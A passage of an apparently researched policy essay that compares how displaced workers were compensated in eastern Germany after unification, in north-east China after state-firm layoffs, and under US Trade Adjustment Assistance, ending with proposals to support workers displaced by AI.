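Unification extended West Germany's social insurance to people who had never paid into it. Workers who lost their jobs drew unemployment pay. Others went onto short-time work, in which a firm cuts hours and the insurance fund replaces part of the lost wage. In February 1991, 22% of eastern employees were in such schemes. Job-creation programmes paid people to do temporary public work, and older workers could retire early. The writer Aron Boks, in an essay in the federal government's yearly report on the east (Bundesregierung, 2025), recalls a grandfather who retired at 55 and several men in the family who became unemployed. Early retirement and job creation kept many people out of the unemployment figures, much as sickness benefits did in Britain's coalfields. By 1992 more than a third of the eastern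 labour force was outside productive employment.

Pensioners gained most. Kohl wanted them to move quickly to the more generous western formula because he thought the GDR, through no fault of theirs, had wasted the fruits of their work. Sinn (2002) found that eastern households had come to receive more pension income than western ones, partly because eastern women had spent more years in paid work. By the late 1990s the average eastern household's after-tax income was more than 80% of the western level, and at least 90% after adjusting for lower prices in the east.

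In 1991 net public transfers to the east were DM 131 billion, or about DM 8,000 per easterner. That was 64% of the east's output and 5% of the west's. In 1996 the shares were still 35% and 4.3%. *Originäre Wirtschaftskraft der neuen Länder noch schwächer als bislang angenommen*, by Lehmann, Ludwig and Ragnitz, reports that transfers supported about a quarter of demand in the east in the mid-2000s.

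A smaller part of the money went on rebuilding. From 1990, the German Unity Fund borrowed money for the eastern budgets. Two "solidarity pacts" followed, the second lasting from 2005 to 2019. The eastern states used the pact money to close gaps in roads and other infrastructure and to make up for their towns' weak tax revenue. A briefing paper for the Deutscher Bundestag gives a total of €3.4 trillion, citing the ifo Institute, an economic research body. About €2.2 trillion of this was social spending, mostly on pensions and other benefits, and about €560 billion went on the fund, the pacts and similar aid meant only for the east. The total overstates the special help because it also includes ordinary federal spending, such as the cost of ministries.

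### Why the west kept paying

Most of the money was paid to meet legal claims and did not depend on anyone's decision to help the east. The GDR joined the Federal Republic under an article of the western constitution that extended almost all western law to the east, so a pensioner in Leipzig had the same kind of legal claim as one in Cologne. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the transfers mainly to the gap between these claims and eastern contributions. When eastern jobs disappeared, contributions fell, claims rose and the payments grew automatically.

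Easterners also had votes that western parties wanted. Their state governments sat in the Bundesrat, the chamber that must approve laws on sharing tax revenue. The threat of migration mattered too, especially in 1990, because anyone in Dresden could move to Munich and claim benefits there. The west could afford the transfers because it had about four times as many people as the east.

Legal claims such as pensions were probably the most durable of these protections. Many westerners grew tired of paying and supported Bavarian politicians' repeated calls for cuts. In 1998 Otto Hauser, the federal government's spokesman, suggested attaching political conditions to further aid for the east. The remark caused a scandal, but the economist Busch thought it was closer to western opinion than the first reactions implied. Such pressure threatened investment grants, which governments had to renegotiate,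 much more than pensions. Workers had no legal right to the jobs that buyers had pledged to the Treuhand, and these were the least secure of all.

East Germans had legal claims on a national system backed by a large economy, which made them more secure than Detroit's retirees, whose claims were on a city that could go bankrupt. But parliament could still change the rules. Despite large protests in eastern cities in the summer of 2004, the federal government replaced the earnings-related benefit for long-term unemployed people in 2005 with a flat rate that left many of them worse off.

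### Hoyerswerda: paying to demolish empty flats

Hoyerswerda, in Saxony, was the centre of the GDR's brown coal and energy industry. Its region lost 150,000 jobs after 1990, and the town shrank from 71,000 people to 37,500, according to the federal environment agency's page *SolarGardenCity Hoyerswerda Altstadt*. In September 1991 crowds attacked hostels for foreign contract workers and asylum seekers for several days, until the authorities moved the hostel residents out of town.

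Most of the town's people lived in large prefabricated blocks. In *ホイヤスヴェルダの縮小政策に関する研究*, a study of the town's demolition policy, Hattori (2016) notes that more than 70% of the flats were empty in some eastern blocks of this type. A half-empty block costs almost as much to run as a full one, because it has the same roof, lifts and heating pipes. For example, two blocks of 100 flats might each cost €150,000 a year to run and bring in €3,000 a year for every occupied flat. With 30 tenants each, they lose €120,000 a year between them. If all 60 tenants move into one block and the landlord demolishes the other, the landlord makes €30,000 a year.

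In 2002 the federal and state governments began a programme called Stadtumbau Ost ("urban redevelopment east"), which paid towns and landlords to demolish empty flats and improve the areas that would remain. The programme's budget was €2.7 billion, according to the research project Shrinking Cities, which says housing companies' appeals for help had forced politicians to act. Officials avoided the word "demolition" and spoke of "taking flats off the market". In ten years the programme removed about 300,000 flats, according to the IRS, a German institute for spatial research.

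Hoyerswerda expected to remove 400 to 600 flats a year for ten years and to build some lower-density housing in their place, according to a paper published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Kohl's party. The town worked out the demolitions with the municipal housing company and the cooperatives that owned the flats. In theory the town had a good deal of control, because it wrote the redevelopment plan it needed to apply for the money. But researchers at TU Chemnitz, a university in Saxony, judged that landlords' accounts and bank lending shaped redevelopment more than elected councils did. The town's current plan, *Städtebauliches Entwicklungskonzept SEKo Stadtumbaugebiet Hoyerswerda* (2025), covers the years to about 2027.

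This was still gentler than County Durham's clearances, because most flats in Hoyerswerda's worst blocks were already empty. The remaining tenants had to move, but usually within the same town.

Flats also stood empty for reasons other than redundancy. About 40% of the people leaving Hoyerswerda moved only to the surrounding area, where they could own a house. The architecture magazine Bauwelt reports that builders completed 773,368 new homes in the east between 1991 and 1999, more than twice as many as the programme later demolished. So governments paid to remove a surplus that came partly from a building boom.

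### Incomes, health, migration and votes

The east has recovered a long way but has not caught up with the west. The table combines figures from Zank and the German federal government's *Entwicklung des Arbeitsmarktes in Ostdeutschland* (2026), an answer to questions from MPs.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person in the east, as a share of the western level | 43% (1991) | 73% (2016) |
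| Gap between western and eastern full-time pay | 24.8% (2014) | 14.0% (2024) |
| Eastern unemployment rate | 18.7% (2005, the peak) | 8.0% (April 2026) |

Eastern unemployment is still about two percentage points above the western rate. Around 1990, life expectancy in the east was about three years lower than in the west for men and more than two years lower for women. The gap has since almost closed for women and shrunk to little more than a year for men.

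The transfers did not stop people from leaving. The population of the former GDR fell from 15.27 million in 1989 to 12.51 million in 2013 (Hattori), mostly because of the upheaval after 1990. By then the flow had slowed. From 2017 to 2022 slightly more people moved from west to east than the other way, and over the eleven years to 2025 the east, excluding Berlin, lost a net total of only about 17,000 people to the west. But many of those who left in the 1990s were young, and much of the rural east is now short of young people.

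Easterners trust the political system less than westerners do. In a 2022 survey for the federal commissioner for the east, 39% of easterners and 59% of westerners were satisfied with how democracy worked in Germany. In the federal election of February 2025, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 20.8% nationally and between 32.5% and 38.6% in each of the five eastern states. The party made further gains in eastern elections in 2026, according to *Warum der Osten nicht an die AfD verloren ist* (2026), an article in the Social Democratic Party's newspaper, *vorwärts*.

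### Does money without control explain the resentment?

Many easterners see unification as something that westerners did to them. In a 2020 survey that Mergele and colleagues cite, only 10% of easterners judged the Treuhand's work successful. Politicians on the far right and the left still campaign against it, 30 years after it closed. In 2019, the AfD's Björn Höcke blamed the Treuhand for the region's impoverishment.

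East Germans are still under-represented in the leadership of important institutions. In July 2026 the federal government told MPs that the presidents of the constitutional court and the six other federal courts all came from western states. Only 8.8% of judges at the highest federal courts were born in the east, where about a fifth of Germans live. According to the government's 2025 report, westerners are over-represented in senior posts in business, the media, universities and the courts, even in the east. Two thirds of eastern millennials, who were too young to work for a Treuhand firm, think it still matters whether someone comes from the east or the west.

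But easterners had a real say in the terms of unification, though very little in what happened to their own workplaces afterwards. They voted for quick unification, and their own government insisted on the wage rate that the Bundesbank had warned against. They also elected state governments, which had seats on the Treuhand's board. Western owners, whom many people resent, kept more firms alive than local owners did.

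The resentment also has material causes. Pay is still lower in the east, and western households own twice as much wealth as eastern households, so many easterners cannot expect help from their parents to buy a home or start a business. Benefits also could not replace everything people had lost. When Boks asks older people about the GDR, most talk about their workplace and its parties.

Timing is also a problem for any explanation based only on the 1990s. The AfD was founded in 2013, and its vote has grown while unemployment and the pay gap have fallen. Its vote has also grown in the west. Easterners' lack of control over privatization probably explains why they blame the Treuhand and westerners, and why they felt so little gratitude for such large transfers. It explains much less of the AfD's current strength. No similar region received the same money and ran its own privatization, so the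 effect of control can't be tested by comparison.

The federal government now treats the underrepresentation of easterners as a problem in its own right and has a plan to bring more of them into its senior posts. In September 2026 Deutschlandfunk's *Ostdeutsche erreichen etwas öfter Spitzenämter in Verwaltung* reported that easterners were reaching top administrative posts slightly more often.

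## Northeast China: laid-off state workers without a vote

Workers laid off by China's state firms in the 1990s could not vote against their government, unlike East Germans, whose government sold their factories in the same decade. State firms laid off 31.4 million people between 1996 and 2000, more than a quarter of their workforce, according to Human Rights Watch's *Paying the Price* (2002). Firms owned by urban collectives cut another 15.2 million jobs, half of their total. In 2002 tens of thousands of laid-off workers marched in three cities of the north-east. Officials paid them part of what they were owed and jailed some of their leaders.

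### What a state job included

For decades the Communist Party had offered urban workers low wages and high welfare. A job in a large state firm, known as an "iron rice bowl", came with lifetime employment, almost free housing, health care, a pension, schooling and cheap food and fuel. China's first labour law, in 1994, replaced lifetime employment with fixed-term contracts, and in September 1997 a Party congress sped up the restructuring and sale of state firms. Independent trade unions were illegal, so workers had no organized say in either decision.

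Many of those who lost their jobs became *xiagang*, or "off-post". The firm sent them home but kept them on its books, and it owed them a monthly allowance, medical costs and retraining. China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers* describes a system with three stages:

1. For up to three years, a re-employment centre, usually inside the worker's old firm, paid a basic living allowance.
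2. Anyone still out of work could then draw unemployment insurance for up to two years.
3. After that, the worker could apply for the minimum living allowance open to all poor city residents.

The first stage relied on firms that were often close to bankruptcy, and Human Rights Watch found that they paid allowances irregularly. The second stage relied on insurance contributions that many employers had failed to make. From May 2001 the government began abolishing xiagang status and moving people straight to unemployment insurance.

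Xiagang workers did not count as unemployed. The official urban unemployment rate was 3.6%, while researchers at a government think tank put joblessness at 8 to 9%. Like incapacity benefits in Britain's coalfields, xiagang status made job losses look much smaller than they were.

### Why the north-east suffered most

In the north-east, at least 20% of urban workers had no job. The region's state factories had driven China's growth in the 1950s, but by the late 1970s they had outdated technology and poor managers. Liaoning province had more state-firm employees than any other province, so it had more people to lay off. The private and foreign firms that hired workers elsewhere had mostly gone to the south and the coast. Many north-eastern cities also depended on one industry. In Daqing, about 300,000 people worked in oil, and there were few other jobs.

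Workers who had accepted low pay in return for security felt cheated. One textile worker in Harbin told Human Rights Watch that she had seen her low wages as a trade for medical care and a pension. Her employer forced her to retire at 48, and from 1999 she received only 70% of her pension.

### Liaoyang: back pay and prison

Liaoyang, an industrial city in Liaoning, had the longest protests. China Labour Bulletin's *The Liaoyang Protest Movement of 2002-03* (2003), an account by a Hong Kong group that campaigned for workers' rights, traces them to the city's Ferro-Alloy Factory. Between 1995 and 2000 its director, Fan Yicheng, stopped paying into the workers' pension and medical funds. The law required a workers' congress to approve a bankruptcy. When the congress met in October 2001, more than 500 riot police stood outside, and officials reportedly tore up ballots against the plan. Detroit's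 pensioners also voted on their own losses, but they were able to reject them.

The factory offered most workers 600 yuan for each year of service. Someone with 20 years would have received 12,000 yuan (about $1,500), enough for five and a half years at 182 yuan a month, the least the city thought a person could live on. The factory mostly did not keep even these promises. More than 3,000 workers had no job and were still owed months of wages.

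The workers had been petitioning officials since 1998. On 11 March 2002, while the national parliament was meeting in Beijing, several thousand of them marched to the city government, and workers from other failing factories joined in. A deputy mayor promised 4.4 million yuan for back pay and said nobody would be arrested. Five days later police secretly detained one of the leaders, a laid-off steelworker named Yao Fuxin. Foreign reporters said 30,000 people marched the next day.

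Over the following months the city paid overdue wages in instalments, refunded some medical bills and gave the poorest families cash or sacks of flour. The official trade union advertised jobs at a private firm that required about 66 hours of work a week with no days off. Meanwhile, the police refused every application to demonstrate.

In May 2003 a court sentenced Yao to seven years in prison and Xiao Yunliang, another leader, to four for subversion, based on alleged links to a banned political party. Chinese officials had earlier told the International Labour Organization that the detained leaders had planned "terrorism and sabotage", but the chairman of Liaoyang's official union told China Labour Bulletin that there had been no violence. Fan received 13 years for smuggling and for causing the loss of state property. China Labour Bulletin believes the workers' leaders would have got longer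 sentences without the continuing protests and foreign news coverage. That is plausible, but the group sympathized with the workers and nobody can test its claim.

### Daqing: a settlement that changed

Daqing's oil workers had received far more money. In late 2000 their company offered about 80,000 of them up to roughly 100,000 yuan each in severance pay. Managers told them to take it or risk getting nothing later. The company then raised their pension and medical insurance contributions by 46%, and in February 2002 it withdrew a heating allowance of 3,000 yuan a year. Some workers had already lost their severance pay in small businesses that failed.

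About 50,000 people protested on 4 March, and a small group of organizers formed an independent union. Police detained at least 60 people and released some only after they promised not to return to the main square. Officials threatened to dock the pay of employed workers whose relatives joined the rallies, and the company withheld bonuses and warned that it would pay none while the protests continued. China Labour Bulletin reports that concessions ended the unrest in Daqing fairly quickly, possibly because the workers had criticized their company and not the city's leaders. Human Rights Watch gives more weight to intimidation, and counted 20,000 people outside the company as late as mid-May.

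In Fushun, a coal city, laid-off miners blocked roads and railways, and officials ended the protests with a little force and a one-time payment of 75 yuan, about $9. Human Rights Watch reports that before 2002, local governments usually stopped labour protests by paying people off or using limited force. Much of the money was already owed to the workers as wages, pensions or severance pay.

### Aid for people the police were watching

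The allowance at the third stage, known as Dibao, became a national programme for cities in 1999. It tops up a household's income to a line set by the local government. If the line is 180 yuan per person per month, a family of three with a monthly income of 300 yuan gets 240 yuan. The number of urban recipients rose from about four million in 2000 to more than 20 million at the end of 2002. The protests probably encouraged this expansion, but the government was also closing the re-employment centres and needed something to replace them.

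A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited by the South China Morning Post, found that only 20 to 30% of households entitled to Dibao received it. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford University, offers an explanation in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020). Around the turn of the century the government became preoccupied with preventing disorder, and officials began steering Dibao towards people they considered a threat to order, such as released prisoners and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government banned in 1999. Pan calls this "repressive assistance".

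Dibao payments give officials a reason to keep in regular contact with people they want to watch. They also make those people dependent on the officials, who can stop the payments. Bitter Winter, a magazine critical of China's religious policy, recounts Pan's meeting with two Falun Gong members on Dibao, who were very afraid and wanted to avoid the government's attention.

Pan's evidence that the method works is mixed. *Repressing with Social Assistance*, a chapter of the book, uses a national survey and official announcements about Dibao. It finds that the aid may not reduce protest on average among the people it targets, though it does deter them from specific acts. Released prisoners often have no job or savings, so many would qualify on income alone. To show that officials favour the targeted people, Pan would need to compare them with equally poor people whom nobody is watching. Local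 officials may also turn away some of those unwatched people because money is short or because they can't check what a family earns. Still, Pan's account fits with the payments in Liaoyang, and it suggests that officials can more easily ignore a poor household if it has never caused trouble. Pan also finds that people who are refused aid sometimes protest.

### Hegang runs out of money

Some north-eastern cities had a reprieve when coal boomed after 2003. The economy of Hegang, a mining city near the Russian border, grew by more than 10% a year, and in 2008 coal companies paid 65% of the city's revenue. Its mayor had warned in 2007 that the city depended too heavily on one industry. Coal prices then fell, and in 2013 the city's economy shrank by 9.5%. Between 2010 and 2020 its population fell by 15.8%, to about 891,000, as Sixth Tone's *Coal, Once a Boon, Turns Chinese Rustbelt City Into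 a Bust* reports.

The main employer was Longmay, a mining group owned by Heilongjiang province. It had 240,000 workers and 180,000 pensioners across the province and lost 6 billion yuan in 2014, according to the South China Morning Post's *The chill wind blowing through China’s ailing coal industry*. Bankruptcy or large layoffs would have made commercial sense, but the newspaper judged that Party leaders could not risk the unrest. Unpaid miners protested during the 2016 session of parliament. Fortune's *In China’s Rustbelt Towns, Displaced Coal and Steel Workers Lose Hope* (2017) describes a $15 billion government fund for such workers as a symbol of the need for stability. Hegang's government later found other jobs for 5,805 former Longmay employees.

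From 2017 to 2021 the city raised only about a fifth of what it spent, and higher levels of government paid for most of the rest. In 2020 the city collected 2.5 billion yuan in social insurance contributions and paid out 7.6 billion. About 200,000 people were paying into the state pension fund, and 169,000 were drawing pensions.

National rules from 2016 require an over-indebted city to stop hiring, cut building projects, sell assets and collect taxes more strictly, and its officials may lose their chance of promotion. The central government would not bail the city out, according to *China’s State Council issues contingency guidelines on local government debt problems* (2016), a bulletin from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. Bloomberg reports that Hegang became the first whole city to go through the procedure. Unlike Yubari's plan, the rules gave the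 council and residents no formal part in changing the terms.

Hegang began cutting spending in June 2021, and its general spending fell by 11.4% that year. In December it cancelled recruitment of lower-level government workers because of its finances (Caixin Global, 2021). The notice spread widely online, and the city deleted it. Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese coal-mining city of Hegang in dire financial straits* adds that the city could not fully pay its existing staff. The city kept money for a reservoir and a high-speed railway.

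The city expected its grants to fall by 40.9% in 2022, or about 3.9 billion yuan, more than it raised itself in a year. But it planned to cut spending by only another 4.7%, so it was probably counting on more money arriving later. Services still suffered. The Japan Times (2023) reported that residents complained of poor heating in a freezing winter, street cleaners were getting their wages two months late, teachers feared for their jobs and taxi drivers said they were getting more traffic fines.

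### The north-east in 2025 and 2026

Beijing still pays for most of what governments in the region do. In 2024 Heilongjiang and its cities raised 145.2 billion yuan and spent 645.5 billion, according to the Heilongjiang Provincial Government's *关于黑龙江省2024年预算执行情况和2025年预算草案的报告*. Songling, a remote forestry district in the province, is even more dependent. In 2025 it raised 26 million yuan itself and received 984 million from higher levels of government, according to the Songling District Finance Bureau's *关于松岭区2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算草案的报告* (2026). Its spending rose by 11% that year, even though the report stresses the need for tight budgets.

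Beijing has also softened its position on local debt. Since 2024 it has allocated 2 trillion yuan a year to deal with "hidden" debt, which local governments took on through companies they own, according to BOFIT (2026). Most of this money replaces hidden loans with cheaper official bonds, which the local governments must still repay. Beijing has also put more pressure on officials by publicly naming some of them over such debts, according to *China publicly names officials in ‘unprecedented’ hidden-debt crackdown. Can it work?* (The Star, September 2026).

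National fiscal policy is tightening too. The Business Times' *China pursues austerity with first fiscal gap cutback since 2023* (2026) reports that the global AI boom has raised China's exports, which makes it less urgent to offset weak demand at home. Higher export income gives a government one less economic reason to support household spending.

### Why the government paid

Fear of unrest explains much of the help for laid-off workers, as it does in some oil states. Human Rights Watch says the Party was especially vulnerable to these protesters because China's constitution describes the state as led by the working class. The Party treated them with more restraint than Falun Gong or people who tried to found political parties. Workers in Liaoyang could fill the main street and threaten to block a railway, which would have been much harder for people scattered across many towns.

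Fear of protest explains less about the grants to Hegang and Songling, because they arrive every year whether or not anyone protests, and they pay for schools and offices as well as benefits. The Party also needs working local governments, and a fast-growing national economy could afford to support them. Without the grants, Hegang would have had to cut far more than it did.

The workers' main weakness was that they could not hold officials to their promises. Chinese law gave them claims to back pay and pensions and a vote on a bankruptcy, much as German law gave claims to pensioners in Leipzig. But the police could keep them out of the bankruptcy meeting, and they could not replace officials who broke their word. Daqing's workers lost their heating allowance about 15 months after they signed their agreements. By then they had given up their jobs and could no longer strike.

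## Trade Adjustment Assistance: the American promise to pay for lost jobs

Unlike China's laid-off state workers, Americans who lost their jobs to imports could vote, join independent unions and claim help under a law written for them. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to support and retrain these workers. It expanded the programme several times, usually to win votes for a trade deal, and let it lapse in 2022. The best recent studies suggest that the aid helped the people who got it, but many others never received it. In 2026 several groups are trying to learn from this record as they design help for workers displaced by AI.

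### Kennedy's bargain

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that if freer trade makes a country richer overall, its government can tax the people who gain, compensate those who lose and still have money left. Suppose a tariff cut saves consumers $100 million and costs workers $40 million in wages. Taxing the consumers $40 million and giving it to the workers would leave the workers no worse off and the consumers $60 million ahead. But the country gains the same $60 million whether or not anyone compensates the workers, so compensation depends on the workers' political strength.

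In 1954 David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, sat on President Dwight Eisenhower's commission on trade policy and proposed aid for people hurt by imports. The commission rejected the idea by 16 votes to one. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026), a history by a former budget official in the Biden administration, describes how the idea revived once politicians needed union support for lower tariffs. John F. Kennedy introduced a similar bill as a senator, and his support for the idea helped him win the unions' endorsement in the 1960 election. As president, he argued that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

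The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 offered eligible workers up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of payments if they took free training. They could also get help with moving. But to qualify, they had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that a trade agreement had caused the imports. Congress had tightened this wording during negotiations, and the tariff commission that judged claims interpreted it even more strictly. The commission received 26 petitions in more than six years and approved none. The White House did little about this, perhaps because it already had its tariff powers. The first approvals came in November 1969.

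### Expansion and retreat

In 1973, President Richard Nixon proposed phasing out the programme and giving all unemployed workers better benefits instead. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, also turned against TAA for a time, as part of a wider dispute over trade. Union officials called it "burial insurance" because it paid workers for losing jobs that the unions wanted to save.

Congress revived the programme in the Trade Act of 1974, which also gave presidents a faster way to get trade deals approved. The act raised the payments, loosened the eligibility test and required a decision within 60 days. Between 1975 and 1981 the government certified 1.3 million workers as eligible.

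In 1980 Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) approved nearly 700,000 workers and 81% of claims. Ronald Reagan became president the next year, persuaded Congress to reduce the payments and proposed ending the programme. His administration approved fewer than 15% of claims in 1981 and 1982. Applications also dropped, and one expert thought many workers believed TAA no longer existed.

This cut came seven years after the trade act, so it was not a simple case of politicians breaking a promise once they had the votes. The surge in claims had made the programme expensive, and a president who wanted to reduce spending had little reason to protect it. But workers' allies in Congress also had no major trade bill to hold up in return. Later expansions mostly came when they did:

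- In 1993, with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Congress extended aid to workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada.
- In 2002 Democrats demanded more aid before they would support new powers to negotiate trade deals. Congress added a tax credit for health insurance and covered workers who made parts for products that competed with imports.
- In 2015 Congress renewed the programme along with the president's negotiating powers.

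Barack Obama's 2009 stimulus law, passed during a recession, included the program's largest expansion since the 1970s. The expansion covered service workers for the first time and paid allowances for up to two and a half years of training. With the recession also causing more layoffs, the government certified about 280,000 workers in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980.

The bargain then broke down because neither party was seeking votes for large new trade deals. Donald Trump preferred tariffs, and Congress did not act when Joe Biden asked it to extend the programme. Unlike East German pensions, TAA needed Congress to keep renewing it, and it lapsed in 2022. Only previously approved workers can still use it, and the second Trump administration has proposed ending their access too.

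### The places that competed with China

The programme faced its hardest test after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Leibenluft cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Chinese competition eliminated as many as two million American jobs. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

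Comparing a total with a yearly figure makes the gap look wider than it was, since 130,000 certified workers a year add up to 1.3 million over a decade. But that count includes workers who lost jobs to imports from any country, and certification only made them eligible to apply for benefits. Flynn (2026), who spent a career at the Labor Department, recalls in *I was a government official in the 1990s* that red tape and a shortage of funds kept many people out of the program. Others ran out of benefits before their training ended.

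Autor and his co-authors measured the damage by comparing places whose industries competed heavily with Chinese goods to places where they did not. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), a review of this research, describes local adjustment as "remarkably slow", with wages and the share of people in the labour force staying low.

Other government programmes replaced little of the lost income. *The China Syndrome*, a 2013 paper, estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced yearly wage income by about $549 per working-age adult and raised government transfers by about $58 per resident. Since only about two thirds of residents are of working age, the transfers replaced roughly a sixth of the lost wages. Medical programmes supplied about $18 of the $58, and Social Security retirement and disability payments together supplied a similar amount. TAA,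 the only programme designed for these workers, supplied well under a dollar. As in Britain's coalfields, disability benefits provided much of the support that would otherwise have come from unemployment aid.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records of individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to separate what happened to the affected places from what happened to their workers. It found that the number of jobs in these places more than recovered after 2010, though the share of residents in work stayed low and manufacturing kept shrinking. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for almost all of the recovery. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries. Most of the original workers stayed in the labour market and grew older in the same towns, but they never fully regained their earnings. An official who looked only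 at the number of jobs would have concluded that these towns no longer needed help.

TAA did almost nothing for the places themselves. A fund for communities hurt by NAFTA received less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out. In 2002 the Senate voted for a wider programme for communities, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Congress created one in 2009 but had repealed it by 2012, on the grounds that it duplicated the work of another agency.

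### Did the aid help the people who got it?

For decades, most evaluations found that Trade Adjustment Assistance did little to help workers recover from losing their jobs. The research firm Mathematica surveyed workers who had begun receiving aid in 1976 and compared them with people who had received only unemployment insurance. Its 1981 report concluded that the programme had done little to reduce recipients' losses. A second Mathematica study, of recipients in the late 1980s, found no substantial gain in earnings from training in the first three years.

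In 2011 Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found that Trade Adjustment Assistance had no effect on employment for recipients as a whole, but they estimated that training made those who took it 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work. This estimate is hard to interpret because people who sign up for training may also be the most determined to find a job.

Mathematica's 2012 evaluation was the most damaging. It estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, before counting any benefit from freer trade. After four years, recipients had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers who had not used the programme, but they had lost a lot of income while training. Mathematica warned that four years might be too short to judge training and that the Great Recession had distorted the results.

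In all these studies, researchers can only partly adjust for the fact that workers who receive trade aid have often lost jobs in dying industries, while other unemployed people may have better prospects. The economist Benjamin Hyman got around this problem in a 2018 paper by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict Labor Department investigators, using 20 years of census data. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether a group of workers got aid depended partly on who handled its case. Workers who received aid and retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industries and move to places with better jobs. The gains faded only in states where training was short.

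Hyman's design is much more convincing than the earlier comparisons, but it measures the effect on workers with borderline cases. People with the clearest claims might have gained more or less.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied a different part of the programme, wage insurance. If a worker aged 50 or over took a new job at lower pay, the government made up part of the difference, up to $10,000. They compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after reaching the qualifying age. Wage insurance raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17% over the first two years, and raised total earnings over four years by $18,000. It also returned more to the government than it cost, because people who found work sooner paid more tax and drew fewer benefits.

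These results answer part of an objection by Michael Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm, who argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The 2012 evaluation partly supports them, since long training did keep people out of work. Wage insurance had the opposite effect, because a worker had to take a job to receive it.

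Refusing aid may also have lost votes for the president's party. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, voters turned against that party more over jobs lost to foreign competition than over other job losses, especially where the government had rejected more of the workers' petitions for aid. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties where the government approved a larger share of petitions gave Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016. People in these places usually voted for a change of president or for tariffs, and no candidate had much to gain from promising to repair TAA.

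### Plans for workers displaced by AI

Leibenluft's brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization focused on inequality, sets out principles for a better programme. The center followed it in November 2026 with *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will eliminate does not justify waiting.

Leibenluft would raise benefits for everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, and add extra help for people hit hardest by AI. Workers in high-risk occupations would qualify automatically when they lost their jobs. The programme would have to approve aid within a fixed number of days after a layoff, and some services would start before the layoff. This would fix TAA's clearest fault, that officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into finding eligible ones.

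The case for helping workers regardless of why they lost their jobs is even stronger for AI than it was for trade, because customs records at least track imports. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) points out that researchers still rely on indirect signs of AI's effect on jobs, such as layoffs in occupations that AI could affect. Some companies may also blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring. If aid depended on the cause, a worker might have to prove something that economists cannot yet measure. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for stronger support after job loss "for any reason".

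Helping everyone through unemployment insurance also leaves gaps. Workers generally need about a year of sufficient earnings to qualify, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, so graduates who never get a first job would receive nothing. The system also excludes most independent contractors, because its money comes from payroll taxes on traditional employers. If AI reduced payroll employment, those taxes would bring in less as claims rose.

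Other plans start paying only when something measurable happens. The table compares their triggers and the problems they might have.

| Proposal | What triggers the help | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden's bill, described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* | A jump in the unemployment rate, which would double benefits to 52 weeks | Could miss heavy losses in a few places |
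| A bill described by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* | Mass unemployment caused by AI | Help would come late |
| The economist Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* | Displacement by AI, then a guaranteed income if joblessness lasts | The first stage needs proof of the cause |

An unemployment trigger works well in a general slump and needs no investigators. But it could have missed the British coalfields, where unemployment was hidden, and the American towns that competed with China, where jobs returned but the share of people working stayed low. A trigger that also counted people who had stopped looking for work would catch more of these cases.

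The Brookings framework is broader than any of these plans but less specific. It sorts policies into four kinds: "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that encourage employers to use AI alongside workers, "buffers" such as unemployment benefits, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth. It calls for stronger and more flexible buffers than TAA, but does not specify what would trigger them, who would pay or what they would cost. Its main advantage over TAA is that it does not rely on compensation alone. Leibenluft notes that politicians used TAA as a reason to avoid trade policies that might have prevented job losses. Illinois has already applied a brake by banning the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.

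Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005), which the economist Robert Litan co-wrote, proposed wage insurance for permanently displaced workers who found new jobs at lower pay, at a cost of roughly $3.5 billion. Workers would qualify whether they had lost the old job to imports, technology or something else, so they would not have to prove the cause, the requirement on which the first 26 petitions had failed. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) made costed proposals for AI. The evidence for wage insurance is better than for any other part of TAA, but it cannot help people who find no job. Any insurance for the AI era would need a second kind of payment for them.

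Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Flynn cites an estimate that AI could eliminate 6% of American jobs, or about 11 million. Paying each of those workers the $10,000 maximum under the old wage insurance would cost $110 billion, less than 2% of one year's federal spending. Income support for people who stayed out of work for years would cost far more. The bill described by Osmonbekov would tax AI tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Leibenluft also suggests taxing those who profit most from AI, which is close to Kaldor's original idea. The 1974 act created a version of this for TAA, a trust fund meant to grow with imports, but no administration put it into operation.

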